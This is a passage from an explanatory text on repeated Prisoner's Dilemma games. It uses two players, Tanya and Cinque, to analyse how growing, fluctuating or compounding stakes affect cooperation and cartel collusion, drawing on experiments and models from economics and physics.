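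Steady growth in demand makes collusion easier if the number of firms stays the same, for the reason already given. But courts and the European Commission have often assumed the opposite. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that entry may explain the disagreement, because growing markets can attract new firms. In their model, if an entrant drives the price down to cost with probability μ in each future period, the required factor rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − μ). So if growth of 10 percent a period brings a chance of entry above about 18 percent, collusion is harder than in a stable market with no entrants.

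The evidence on growth is mixed too. According to *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, Asch and Seneca concluded in 1975 that slow-growing firms have more incentive to collude, but Dick found in 1996 that American export cartels were more common in growing industries.

A temporary boom has the opposite effect to steady growth. Suppose this round's stakes are doubled but all later stakes are normal. Tanya gains 4 by defecting and still loses only 2 in each later round, so the grim-trigger limit on the interest rate falls from 100 to 50 percent. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) applied this reasoning to firms whose demand varies. In the model, demand is independent from one period to the next, so a boom raises the gain from cheating without raising the expected loss from a price war.

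Unlike Tanya and Cinque, firms can respond by colluding a little less. Suppose two firms could share a monopoly profit of 60 in a slump or 140 in a boom, slumps and booms are equally likely, and δ = 0.55. The firms can sustain the monopoly price in a slump. In a boom, each would rather cheat than accept half of 140, so they cut the price until their joint profit falls to about 94, the most they can sustain. If the boom increases demand by the same proportion at every price, the monopoly price is the same in both states, and customers pay less in the boom than in the slump.

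Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. In an earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they were surprised to find that cement prices moved strongly against the business cycle, because the cement industry was a standard example for the common belief that price wars happen in recessions.

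Real booms usually give firms some information about future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, therefore let demand rise and fall in a cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest when demand peaks, but a firm has least to lose from a price war when demand is about to fall. Both effects appear when the stakes in Tanya and Cinque's game repeat the pattern 1, 2, 3, 2. The table gives the lowest δ at which cooperating is worthwhile in each round, if both players would otherwise cooperate throughout.

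| Point in the cycle | Stake | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1 | 0.31 |
| Rising | 2 | 0.45 |
| Top | 3 | 0.62 |
| Falling | 2 | 0.55 |

The two middle rounds have the same stakes, but cooperation needs more patience in the one where stakes are falling. Likewise, Haltiwanger and Harrington found that at the same level of demand, colluding firms charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising. They concluded that collusion is hardest during recessions. Cooperation is hardest at the top of this short cycle, but in longer cycles, according to Ivaldi and colleagues, the hardest point is the start of a recession, when demand is still high but declining.

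The predicted effect of booms on collusive prices depends on how demand changes over time. In *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997), markets switch at random between fast and slow growth. Collusive prices may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and may fall in booms if slow growth tends to follow. *Cartel formation and the business cycle* examined cartels detected in the European Union and couldn't confirm that more of them form in any particular phase of the cycle.

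### Interest rates that change

The interest rate can fluctuate even if the stakes don't. In Dal Bó's model, firms learn the current discount factor before setting their prices, and each period's factor is independent of the others. When the factor is high, firms can sustain higher prices. But if the factor becomes more volatile, they sustain lower prices and profits, even if its average stays the same.

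If δ is always 0.6, Tanya and Cinque can cooperate in every round. Now suppose that δ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 in each round, which also averages 0.6. When δ is 0.3, even cooperating in every later round is worth only 1.5 more than permanent defection, and Tanya can gain 2 by defecting now. When δ is 0.9, cooperating in half of the later rounds is worth 2.25 more than permanent defection, which is enough to deter her. So the players can cooperate only in the rounds when δ is 0.9, and the high δ in those rounds doesn't make up for the low δ in the others.

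Dal Bó warns that the results may not hold if the discount factor isn't independent from one period to the next. Some other models predict that a high discount factor lowers prices, because firms that care about the future cut prices now to win customers who will stay with them.

Evidence from cartels only partly supports the simple interest-rate argument. Levenstein and Suslow collected data on 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and analysed 247 of them in detail. Those 247 were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, as the argument predicts. But the sample contains only cartels that prosecutors caught, and prosecution ended many of them.

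Forsbacka, Le Coq and Marvão (2025), in *Cartels as Shock Absorbers*, found the reverse in Sweden between 1947 and 1993, when cartels were legal there. Higher interest rates led to more new cartels and fewer breakups. They suggest that firms used cartels to cope with economic instability, including high borrowing costs. Legal cartels may also have had less need for the threat of a price war, so these results are weaker evidence about secret cartels.

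Interest rates can affect the gain from cheating as well as the present value of future payoffs. Severin Lenhard, in a discussion paper from the University of Bern, points out that a low rate makes investing cheaper, and so makes it more profitable to deviate from a cartel agreement. In Lenhard's model, cartels are most stable when rates are low or high and least stable in between, a prediction supported by data on 615 firms. If Lenhard is right, the payoffs themselves depend on the interest rate, and we can't predict the effect of a rate change by changing only the discount factor in the old formula.

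### Starting small

If growing stakes encourage cooperation, people might be able to build trust by starting with small stakes and leaving most of the money for later. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested this in *Building rational cooperation*, using two-round games. In each round, a player could either take x points or give the other player 3x, so the payoffs were T = 4x, R = 3x, P = x and S = 0. The two values of x always added up to 10, but the split between the rounds varied.

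By backward induction, selfish players who know that everyone else is selfish should defect in both rounds, however the payoffs are split between them. Andreoni and Samuelson assumed that many people prefer to cooperate if the other player is likely enough to cooperate, and that this threshold varies from person to person. Cooperating in round 1 then makes a player look more cooperative, which encourages the other to cooperate in round 2.

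A player who cares only about money gains x₁ by defecting in round 1, whatever the other player does. If cooperating instead raises the chance that the other player cooperates in round 2 by q, it gains 3x₂ × q on average. Cooperating in round 1 is therefore worthwhile if 3x₂ × q is greater than x₁. When the stakes are equal, q must be above a third. If 90 percent of the stakes are in round 2, an increase of just under 4 percentage points is enough.

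The 110 participants, all students at the University of Wisconsin, each played 20 of these games, with a different partner each time. The table gives results for some of the splits. The joint payoff is the total for both players over both rounds, and could range from 20 to 60 points.

| Share of stakes in round 2 | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 2 | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
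| 0% | 13% | – | 25.4 |
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 100% | – | 10% | 24.2 |

Moving stakes to round 2 greatly increased cooperation in round 1. But it also moved money into the round where most people defected, so the joint payoff rose and then fell as more of the stakes were moved. Andreoni and Samuelson estimated that it was highest when the second round's stakes were one and a half to two times as large as the first's.

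First-round cooperation rose gradually, which fits the assumption that people vary a lot. If the only types were selfish players and tit-for-tat players, and everyone knew how common each type was, the selfish players would all start cooperating at the same split.

Some of the rise occurs simply because people cooperate more when it costs them less. When round 2 had only 10 percent of the stakes, 38 percent of participants cooperated in it, although there was no later round to invest in. When round 1 had 10 percent of the stakes, 78 percent cooperated in it. The 40-point difference is better evidence that participants were investing in later cooperation.

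Cooperating in round 1 often failed to secure cooperation in round 2. When both rounds had something at stake, both players cooperated in round 1 in 232 games, but in only 26 of those did both cooperate again in round 2. Starting small therefore raised earnings mainly by increasing cooperation in the first round, and did little to sustain it in the second. Cooperation also became less common as participants gained experience, although the way the stakes were split between the rounds still had an effect. Andreoni and Samuelson suspected that the best final stake would be larger relative to the first in a longer game, but they tested only two rounds.

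## Earnings that become the next round's stake

Andreoni and Samuelson fixed the stakes for both rounds before play began. In many partnerships, though, the next stake depends on how the partners have just treated each other. Two traders who deal honestly, for example, may have more capital for their next deal.

Suppose that Tanya and Cinque share a stake that starts at 1 and multiplies all four payoffs. It grows by 20 percent after a round of mutual cooperation and stays the same after any other round. If they always cooperate, each gets 3, then 3.6, then 4.32, and so on. In present value, each payoff is 1.2δ times the one before, so the total is 3/(1 − 1.2δ) if δ is below about 0.83. (Above that, the total is infinite.)

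If Tanya defects against grim trigger, she gets 5 now. The stake then never grows again, so she gets 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − 1.2δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition for cooperation simplifies to 4.8δ² − 7δ + 2 ≤ 0, which holds once δ reaches about 0.39. The threshold is the same in later rounds because the stake, which is about 6.2 after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, multiplies the payoffs from cooperating and defecting equally.

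With a constant stake, the threshold was 0.5. If the stake grew by 20 percent whatever the players did, the threshold would be 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. The table compares the three cases at δ = 0.4.

| Stake | Always cooperate | Defect from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| Grows 20% every round | 5.77 | 5.92 |
| Grows 20% only after mutual cooperation | 5.77 | 5.67 |

Cooperating is worth 5.77 whether growth is automatic or depends on mutual cooperation. But a defector's later payoffs of 1 grow only if growth is automatic.

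The difference is much larger against tit for tat.

| Stake | Grim-trigger threshold | Tit-for-tat threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Grows 20% every round | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Grows 20% only after mutual cooperation | 0.39 | 0.42 |

With a constant stake, Tanya can defect once against tit for tat, accept one round of retaliation and go back to the payoffs she had before. When earnings become the next round's stake, she also loses two rounds of growth, so every later payoff is about 31 percent smaller than it would have been.

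Mutual permanent defection is still an equilibrium at every discount factor, however fast the stake can grow, because neither player can make it grow alone.

### Why the zero point now matters

Adding the same number to all four payoffs changes the threshold when the players' moves determine the stake, unlike in the earlier cases. If we subtract 1 from each payoff, they become 4, 2, 0 and −1, and the grim-trigger condition becomes 2/(1 − 1.2δ) ≥ 4. The threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.42, the same as with automatic growth, because mutual defection now yields 0 whether or not the stake grows. If we instead add 1 to each original payoff, the threshold falls to 0.37.

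Cardinal utilities are therefore not enough to work out what Tanya should do. To say that a stake has grown by 20 percent, we need to know where zero is. Dollars have a natural zero, but the zero of a cardinal utility scale is usually arbitrary.

### Cooperation before a known last round

Backward induction led to defection in every round because the later rounds were worth the same to Tanya whatever she did in the current one. This is no longer true if the moves in one round set the stake for the next.

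In a two-round game without discounting, the first stake is 1. The second stake is G if both players cooperate in round 1, and 1 otherwise. Both defect in round 2 because nothing follows it, and each gets G or 1. Adding this payoff to those from the first round gives these totals when G = 4.

| | Cinque cooperates first | Cinque defects first |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya cooperates first | 7, 7 | 1, 6 |
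| Tanya defects first | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Cinque cooperates in round 1, Tanya gets 3 + G by cooperating and 5 + 1 by defecting, so she should cooperate when G is above 3. Backward induction still works, but it now allows cooperation in round 1 even though both players know they will defect in round 2.

The first round has become a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's move, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. Tanya still needs to trust Cinque, because if she cooperates and he defects, she ends up with 1 instead of the 2 she would get by defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected total if she puts the chance that he cooperates above 1/(G − 2), which is 50 percent when G = 4 and 12.5 percent when G = 10. Even if both know that mutual cooperation would be better for both, each may defect for fear that the other will.

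In general, G has to be above 1 + (T − R)/P. The larger stake is attractive only because mutual defection in round 2 has a positive payoff, so if P were zero, no value of G would be high enough.

The second stake has to more than triple in this example, but a much lower growth rate is enough in a longer game. Suppose the stake again grows by 20 percent after mutual cooperation, and the players will defect in each of the k rounds after this one. Against a cooperator, Tanya gets 3 + 1.2k by cooperating and 5 + k by defecting, so cooperating is better if k is above 10.

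In a game of exactly 20 rounds, both players can cooperate for the first nine and defect for the last eleven. Each earns about 119, compared with 20 if both defect throughout. Neither has to threaten to punish a defection, or doubt that the other is rational, as players do in the model by Kreps and colleagues. A player who defects early leaves both with a smaller stake in later rounds.

This depends on the players' patience as well as the length of the game. With 20 percent growth, later rounds of mutual defection are worth enough only if δ is above about 0.91, however many rounds there are.

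### Games in which moves change the next game

Lloyd Shapley introduced a general framework for such situations in 1953. In a *stochastic game*, the players are always in one of several *states*, each with its own payoffs. A transition rule determines the next state from the current one and the players' moves, sometimes with an element of chance. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state. (The name applies even when nothing is random.)

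Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) used computer simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* to study which strategies spread in such games. In their main two-player example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2 in game 1 or by 1.2 in game 2. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas. The players play game 1 if both cooperated in the previous round, and game 2 otherwise.

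The simulated population had 100 members, whose moves could depend on the current game and on what happened in the previous round. Members tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally tried a strategy at random. They cooperated little when they always played game 1 or always played game 2, but quickly reached nearly full cooperation when their moves determined which game came next.

Hilbe and colleagues trace this to a strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose both players use it in game 1 and one of them defects once. Both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. The table gives the defector's payoffs over these three rounds.

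| | Defects | Both defect | Both cooperate again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always game 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Moves determine the game | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Cooperating throughout earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in either case. Defecting therefore earns the same total if the game never changes, but 0.8 less if the first round of renewed cooperation takes place in the poorer game.

Players can spend most of their time in the better game without cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight rules that choose between two games according to how many players have just cooperated. Players spent more time in the better game under six of the rules, but cooperated under only two. In both, mutual cooperation led to the better game and mutual defection to the worse one. Which game followed a one-sided defection made no difference.

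In a four-player version, players contributed to a shared fund, and the computer multiplied the contributions and divided them equally. The multiplier was 1.6 after everyone had cooperated and 1 after nobody had. When a single defection immediately reduced it to its lowest level, the cooperation rate was 90 percent. When defection reduced it gradually or after a delay, the rate was between 68 and 77 percent. When the multiplier stayed at 1.6 whatever the players did, the rate was only 15 percent. Players cooperated least when the multiplier was always high, because defection could not reduce it.

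The three-round comparison is evidence about rational players because it shows when someone gains by defecting instead of following win-stay, lose-shift. The cooperation rates don't show what rational players would do, since the members of these populations imitate success rather than work out their best move.

The players also knew which game they were in. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that cooperation sometimes requires this knowledge, but in other games it is most common when players lack it.

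### Experiments with a low and a high state

*Experimenting with equilibrium selection in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2017) tested how people behave when their moves change the stakes. Undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played repeated games in which each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. Each game started in a low state, moved to a high state once both players cooperated, and returned to the low state only if both then defected. The payoffs, in cents, were as follows.

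| State | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 125 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| High | 280 | 200 | 190 | 130 |

As in the two-round example, players can cooperate to reach the high state and then defect, without punishing each other. They then alternate between the two states, which is worth $5.54 to each player at the start. A player who defects in the first round gains 25 cents but delays the move to the high state, and can expect $5.41 instead of $5.54. The alternating pattern is the only symmetric equilibrium in which players' moves depend only on the current state.

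Players can do better by also cooperating in the high state, but then they need a way to punish defection. Vespa and Wilson estimate that about a fifth of participants followed the alternating strategy and that most of the others tried to keep cooperating. In the last five of each participant's 15 games, a little over half of the choices in the high state were cooperative.

When the state changed at random instead, cooperation in the high state fell to just under 10 percent. Cooperation was slightly above 20 percent in high-state games when each game stayed in one state throughout. Grim trigger can't sustain cooperation in those games, because it requires a continuation probability of at least 80/90, or about 0.89, and the actual probability was 0.75.

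A later experiment, Vespa and Wilson's *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (2019), separated the effect of the transition rule from that of the temptation to defect. It kept the low-state payoffs and used two versions of the high state, both with R at 180 and P at 150. T and S were 250 and 75 in the easy version, and 300 and 25 in the difficult one. The state could stay fixed for a whole game, change at random after the first round, or depend on the players' moves as before. Each of the 252 participants played 15 games under one of the six combinations.

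In the difficult version, cooperating forever from the high state earns an expected $7.20. If the state is fixed, a player who defects against grim trigger gets $3.00 now and $1.50 in each later round, an expected $7.50 in total. If the players' moves determine the state, the defector gets $3.00 and then $1.50, but mutual defection then returns the game to the low state, where each later round pays only $0.60, and the expected total falls to $5.48. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation in the high state only if the players' moves determine the state. In the easy version, it can do so under all three rules.

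The table gives the cooperation rates in the last five games.

| How the state changed | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole game | 60% | 35% |
| At random | 56% | 38% |
| According to the players' moves | 63% | 61% |

The greater temptation sharply reduced cooperation under the first two rules but barely affected it under the third, as the equilibrium calculation predicts. When moves determine the state, always cooperating earns 167 percent more than always defecting, compared with 33 to 39 percent more under the other rules. This advantage might also explain the result, but it was just as large in the easy version, where the cooperation rates hardly differed.

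Participants also seem to have understood the incentives from the instructions. In the first round of their first game, 76 percent cooperated when players' moves determined the state, compared with 38 to 64 percent in the other groups.

Equilibrium theory predicted behaviour less well in the low state. Cooperation there can be part of an equilibrium in all six conditions, even if players always defect in the high state. With fixed states, the low-state game is identical in the easy and difficult versions, yet participants cooperated in 64 percent of their low-state choices in the easy version and only 46 percent in the difficult one. This gap was absent at the start of the sessions and emerged as participants gained experience. Those who had played more high-state games cooperated less in the low state.

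A similar problem arose within games when the state changed at random. The table shows how many of the pairs that cooperated in the low state in round 1 were still cooperating when they were in that state again in round 5.

| High state | Still cooperating |
|---|---|
| Easy | 79% |
| Difficult | 43% |

Players who had stopped cooperating when the stakes were high often failed to resume when the stakes were low again. So someone deciding whether to cooperate now may need to consider whether cooperation can last through the rounds when defection is most tempting.

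### Wealth that becomes the next endowment

In these experiments, a pair could only move between two sets of payoffs. In *Growth and inequality in public good provision*, Gächter, Mengel and colleagues (2017) let participants put all their earnings back into a *public goods game*, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared account.

Participants at Maastricht University formed groups of four that stayed together for 10 or 15 periods. Everyone started with 20 tokens. In each period, they could keep their tokens or put some in a group account, where the total grew by 50 percent before they shared it equally. A contributor got back only 0.375 tokens for each one contributed, although the group gained 0.5. Members began each new period with the tokens they had at the end of the previous one, and Gächter and colleagues paid them five cents for each token they had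 after the last period.

Thirty-eight groups played this game, and another 36 played a version in which members could also punish each other after each period. A member could spend one token to remove three from someone else.

If everyone is selfish and this is common knowledge, nobody should ever contribute. In the two-round game with Cinque, a larger stake was valuable even if both players went on to defect, but here an endowment doesn't grow unless somebody contributes. If nobody will contribute in the last period, contributing in the second-last period only loses the contributor 0.625 of each token, and the same argument applies to every earlier period.

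A small doubt about the others can change this, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues. Suppose the other three members might start by contributing ten tokens and then match the lowest contribution in the group. Gächter and colleagues calculate that in a ten-period game, some contributions are worthwhile for a selfish player who thinks this is at least about 3 percent likely. If endowments were the same in every period, the probability would have to be several times higher.

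### Larger contributions from larger endowments

Without punishment, participants contributed about 10 tokens each in the first period, and the amount generally rose from period to period as they grew richer. As a share of what they had, though, their contributions fell, as contributions usually do in ordinary public goods games.

| | Share of endowment contributed |
|---|---|
| Period 1 | About 55% |
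| Periods 8 to 10 | About 35% |
| Period 15, in the longer games | 10–20% |

A group can contribute more tokens over time while contributing a smaller share of its wealth, because its wealth grows each period by half the share it contributes. If a group contributes 40 percent of its tokens, it has 20 percent more in the next period. It could then reduce its share to 35 percent and still contribute 5 percent more tokens than before. The rising amounts therefore show that earlier cooperation made groups richer, not that people became more willing to cooperate.

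The shares are still some evidence that reinvestment helps. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Gächter with a new, fixed endowment in each period, contributions started at a similar share but fell to about 10 percent by period 10. With reinvestment, they were still about 35 percent in that period. But in the longer games they had fallen to a level similar to Fehr and Gächter's by period 15, so reinvestment may delay the decline without preventing it. Investment also cannot explain why people contributed 35 percent in the last period of the shorter games, when there was nothing left to invest in.

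Gächter and colleagues also ran a version without growth, in which they rescaled the endowments before each period so that every group again had 80 tokens. Contributions were close to zero. But the rescaling also removed any benefit to the group from contributing before the last period, so it isn't a clean test of whether growth encourages people to cooperate.

### Rich groups and poor groups

Every group started with 80 tokens. The table shows how many they had at the end.

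| | Poorest group | Median | Mean | Richest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods, no punishment | 158 | 299 | 440 | 1,663 |
| 10 periods, punishment | 0 | 143 | 540 | 2,724 |
| 15 periods, no punishment | 155 | 422 | 1,503 | 8,687 |
| 15 periods, punishment | 0 | 248 | 713 | 5,096 |

Most groups increased their tokens but ended with far fewer than they could have. If everyone had contributed everything, a group would have had more than 3,000 tokens after 10 periods and about 35,000 after 15.

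Without punishment, the richest group was more than 10 times as rich as the poorest after 10 periods, and more than 55 times as rich after 15. Compounding magnifies differences in cooperation. A group that always contributes 60 percent of its wealth grows by 30 percent a period, and one that always contributes 20 percent grows by 10 percent. The first is about five times as rich as the second after 10 periods and twelve times as rich after 15, although it contributes only three times the share of its wealth.

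Punishment usually raises contributions in ordinary public goods games, and over a long enough game it raises earnings too. Here, members who could punish contributed a larger share, about 60 percent in most periods, but their groups didn't end up richer. In the ten-period games, the median group with punishment ended with less than half as much as the median group without it. In the longer games, mean wealth was also much lower with punishment, but a rank test, which gives less weight to a few very rich groups, showed no clear difference.

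One reason is that destroyed tokens can't grow. If a group's tokens grow by 20 percent a period, losing one in period 2 leaves the group with about four fewer by period 10. Another reason is that members who contribute little end up with more tokens, so they have more to spend on punishment. In the more unequal of the ten-period groups, high contributors lost more tokens through punishment by low contributors than low contributors lost through punishment by them.

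When punishment was possible, groups with more inequality early on tended to end up poorer. Gächter and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the ten-period games with punishment, the groups that ended up poorer than the median had an average Gini coefficient of 0.27 in period 2, compared with 0.11 for the richer groups. Without punishment, the average was 0.13 for both.

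In another version, Gächter and colleagues equalised endowments within each group before every period. Average contributions rose by 26 tokens without punishment and by 42 with it. This suggests that inequality itself reduces cooperation, but they also changed the payment rule, which may also have raised contributions.

### From groups of four back to two players

We can't infer from the experiment what discount factor Tanya needs to cooperate with Cinque. Participants received their earnings only at the end, so they had no reason to discount earlier and later periods differently. They could also contribute any amount, and when punishment was unavailable, they couldn't retaliate against one free-rider without also hurting the other two members. In a two-player game, Cinque can withhold cooperation from Tanya without affecting anyone else.

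The rule carries over to two players, however. Suppose each starts with 1 token and contributes either everything or nothing. Both end the round with 1.5 if both contribute, and with 1 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player ends with 0.75 and the other with 1.75. These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players now have separate stakes, which become unequal when one exploits the other.

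If Tanya exploits Cinque twice in a row, she has about 2.31 tokens and he has about 0.56. If both then contributed everything, each would get 2.16. Cinque would be far better off than if neither contributed, but Tanya would be worse off, so the round is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. This happens whenever one player has more than three times as much as the other. It can't happen with a common stake, which always grows by the same amount for both.

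In a group of four, one period of free-riding can be enough to make full contribution by everyone a loss for the free-rider. If three members contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider has 42.5 tokens and the others have 22.5 each. If everyone then contributed everything in the next period, each would end up with 41.25, which would nearly double the others' wealth but leave the free-rider 1.25 tokens poorer.

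## Returns that multiply wealth at random

Suppose the game multiplies each player's own wealth. Defecting alone multiplies it by 1.5, mutual cooperation by 1.3, mutual defection by 1.1 and cooperating alone by 0.9. If Tanya and Cinque start with $100 each and she defects while he cooperates, she takes $150 into the next round and he takes $90.

After several rounds, a player's wealth is the starting amount times the product of each round's factor. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors. If the players take turns exploiting each other, each multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 every two rounds. That is a factor of 1.162 a round, the *geometric mean* of 1.5 and 0.9, which is less than their ordinary average of 1.2.

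A larger factor has a larger logarithm, so the game in logarithms is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Compounding doesn't make cooperation rational before a known last round either, because the defector takes more wealth into the later rounds, which doesn't happen with a common stake that grows only after mutual cooperation.

Compounding does move the grim-trigger threshold, as rescaling the payoffs did earlier. If each round simply adds $50, $30, $10 or −$10, the threshold is 20/40 = 0.5. If the factors compound and Tanya values the logarithm of her final wealth, it is

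(ln 1.5 − ln 1.3)/(ln 1.5 − ln 1.1) = 0.143/0.310 = 0.46.

We can read this as the lowest continuation probability at which she should cooperate. If she cares about her expected final wealth instead, the threshold drops to 0.38, because expected wealth gives more weight to the rare long games in which a cooperator becomes very rich.

### A coin toss that ruins most players

The difference between expected wealth and its logarithm becomes much larger when the factors are random. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) give the example of a fair coin toss that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, and a long run of tosses contains about as many wins as losses. The typical growth factor is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949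 a round.

After two tosses, $100 has become $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four equally likely results are losses. After 100 tosses, a few enormous fortunes raise the expected amount to about $13,150, but the median is 52 cents and only about 14 percent of players are ahead.

If each toss added 50 cents or took away 40 cents regardless of the player's wealth, the average gain would be 5 cents a toss, and a player who could keep playing would almost certainly come out ahead eventually.

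### What pooling does

Suppose Tanya and Cinque each toss their own coin, then pool their wealth and split it equally before the next round. With probability 1/4 both win, and each player's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5. With probability 1/4 both lose, and the factor is 0.6. Otherwise one wins and one loses, and the factor is the average, 1.05. The typical growth factor is

1.5^(1/4) × 1.05^(1/2) × 0.6^(1/4) = 0.998.

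With three players, the possible factors are 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. This gives

1.5^(1/8) × 1.2^(3/8) × 0.9^(3/8) × 0.6^(1/8) = 1.016.

| Players who pool | Typical growth factor | Typical wealth after 100 rounds, from $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | $0.52 |
| 2 | 0.998 | $82 |
| 3 | 1.016 | $480 |
| 10 | 1.040 | $5,120 |

Expected wealth is the same in every row, about $13,150. Pooling only brings the typical result closer to it.

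The calculation follows *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (Yaari and Solomon, 2008), which assumes that every player stakes everything in every round and that the whole group then shares the total equally. In the paper's main example, the coin multiplies wealth by 2 or 1/3. Players alone or in pairs are eventually ruined, but the wealth of groups of three or more grows.

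Small changes in timing affect the growth rate. If Tanya and Cinque toss in turn and split their wealth after each toss, each toss risks only half of the total. The total is then multiplied by 1.25 or 0.8, which cancel exactly, so the typical growth factor is 1 instead of 0.998.

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, study the same effect when wealth fluctuates continuously. They use *geometric Brownian motion*, in which wealth grows at an average rate μ and random shocks of size σ push it up or down in proportion to its current level. Expected wealth grows at the rate μ, but over a long time one player's wealth grows at μ − σ²/2. The growth rate is lower because a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise. For example, a rise of 10 percent and a fall of 10 percent multiply wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a loss of 1 percent over two rounds, or about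 half of 0.1² per round.

If N players with independent luck share equally after every step, each gets the average of N shocks. Averaging divides the variance by N, so σ² becomes σ²/N and the long-run growth rate rises to

μ − σ²/2N.

With μ = 5 percent and σ = 40 percent, a lone player's wealth shrinks at 3 percent, a pair's grows at 1 percent and a group of four's grows at 3 percent. But if every two players' shocks have a correlation of 0.5, even a huge group's wealth can't grow faster than 1 percent, because pooling doesn't protect anyone from bad luck that hits everyone at once.

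### The luckier player's temptation

Neither calculation gives the players a choice about sharing. Peters and Adamou imagine a mutation that "hard-wires" it, as when cells start to share a membrane, and they assume that sharing costs nothing. Hard-wiring may suit cells, but Tanya can change her mind. If she wins the toss and Cinque loses, she has $150 and he has $60. Pooling leaves them with $105 each, which costs her $45. Peters and Adamou acknowledge that the luckier partner could raise his or her own expected wealth by breaking the pact. Even if both players want a binding agreement before the toss, one of them usually has a reason to regret it afterwards.

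Yaari and Solomon answer that defectors harm the group they depend on. In the smallest group that can grow, one defector makes the rest decline, and eventually the defector declines too. They accept that a player in a larger group might be tempted to defect, but argue that groups in which everyone shares will outgrow groups with a defector. This explains why sharing groups might win a competition, but it doesn't give a player in a larger group a reason to hand over $45.

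Repetition can make sharing rational. Suppose Tanya and Cinque pool their wealth each round until one of them refuses, and never pool again afterwards. Suppose also that Tanya values the logarithm of her wealth. If she refuses when she is the luckier player, she starts the next round with 150/105, or 1.43 times, as much as if she had shared. But her typical growth factor then falls from 0.998 to 0.949, which cancels the advantage in about seven rounds. Sharing is therefore rational for her if the continuation probability is 0.88 or higher, because she can then expect at least seven more rounds. If the players knew which round was the last, the luckier one would refuse to share in it, and by backward induction would refuse in every earlier round too.

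The minimum continuation probability of 0.88 applies only if a player without a partner has to keep staking everything. In 1956, John Kelly worked out what fraction of their wealth a gambler should stake for the fastest long-run growth. For this coin the fraction is a quarter, which gives a lone player a growth factor of 1.006, higher than that of two players who pool but stake everything. Yaari and Solomon point out that players can combine the two methods. If Tanya and Cinque pool and each stakes half, their growth factor is 1.012. But losing her partner now lowers Tanya's growth factor by only 0.6 percent, so she will share after a win only if the continuation probability is at least about 0.97.

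### Sharing without threats

In *Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth*, Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2022) say that the earlier results don't explain why sharing would be stable, and they treat the decision to share as a game. Each player chooses once and for all how much to pay into a common pot, which the players split equally whatever each paid in. For a single round of the coin toss, with each player putting in everything or nothing, Tanya's typical growth factors are as follows.

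| | Cinque shares | Cinque keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya shares | 0.998 | 0.474 |
| Tanya keeps | 1.489 | 0.949 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But suppose each player makes the same choice in every round. If Cinque always shares and Tanya never does, he gives her half of his wealth each time and soon has almost nothing left to give. Her growth factor then falls back to 0.949, as if she were alone. For about 16 rounds, the average logarithm of her wealth is higher than it would have been if she had shared too, and after that it is lower.

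Fant and colleagues prove a stronger result for two players in continuous time who care only about long-run growth. Each does best by sharing at a slightly higher rate than the other, so full sharing is the only equilibrium, even without punishment. If sharing has a cost, or good and bad luck tend to persist, the players share only part of their wealth in equilibrium. Below a critical time horizon, they share nothing.

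In a simulation of natural selection, Fant and colleagues paired 100 individuals in each generation and let them reproduce in proportion to their final wealth. Sharing almost disappeared when each pair played for 20 steps, and became nearly complete when each played for 2,000.

This result depends heavily on the infinite horizon. A player who cares only about the long-run growth rate ignores any single gain, however large, because its effect on the average shrinks to zero. Tanya would be indifferent to losing half her money today as long as the loss didn't slow her growth afterwards. If she expects to stop after ten rounds, the proof gives her no reason to share.

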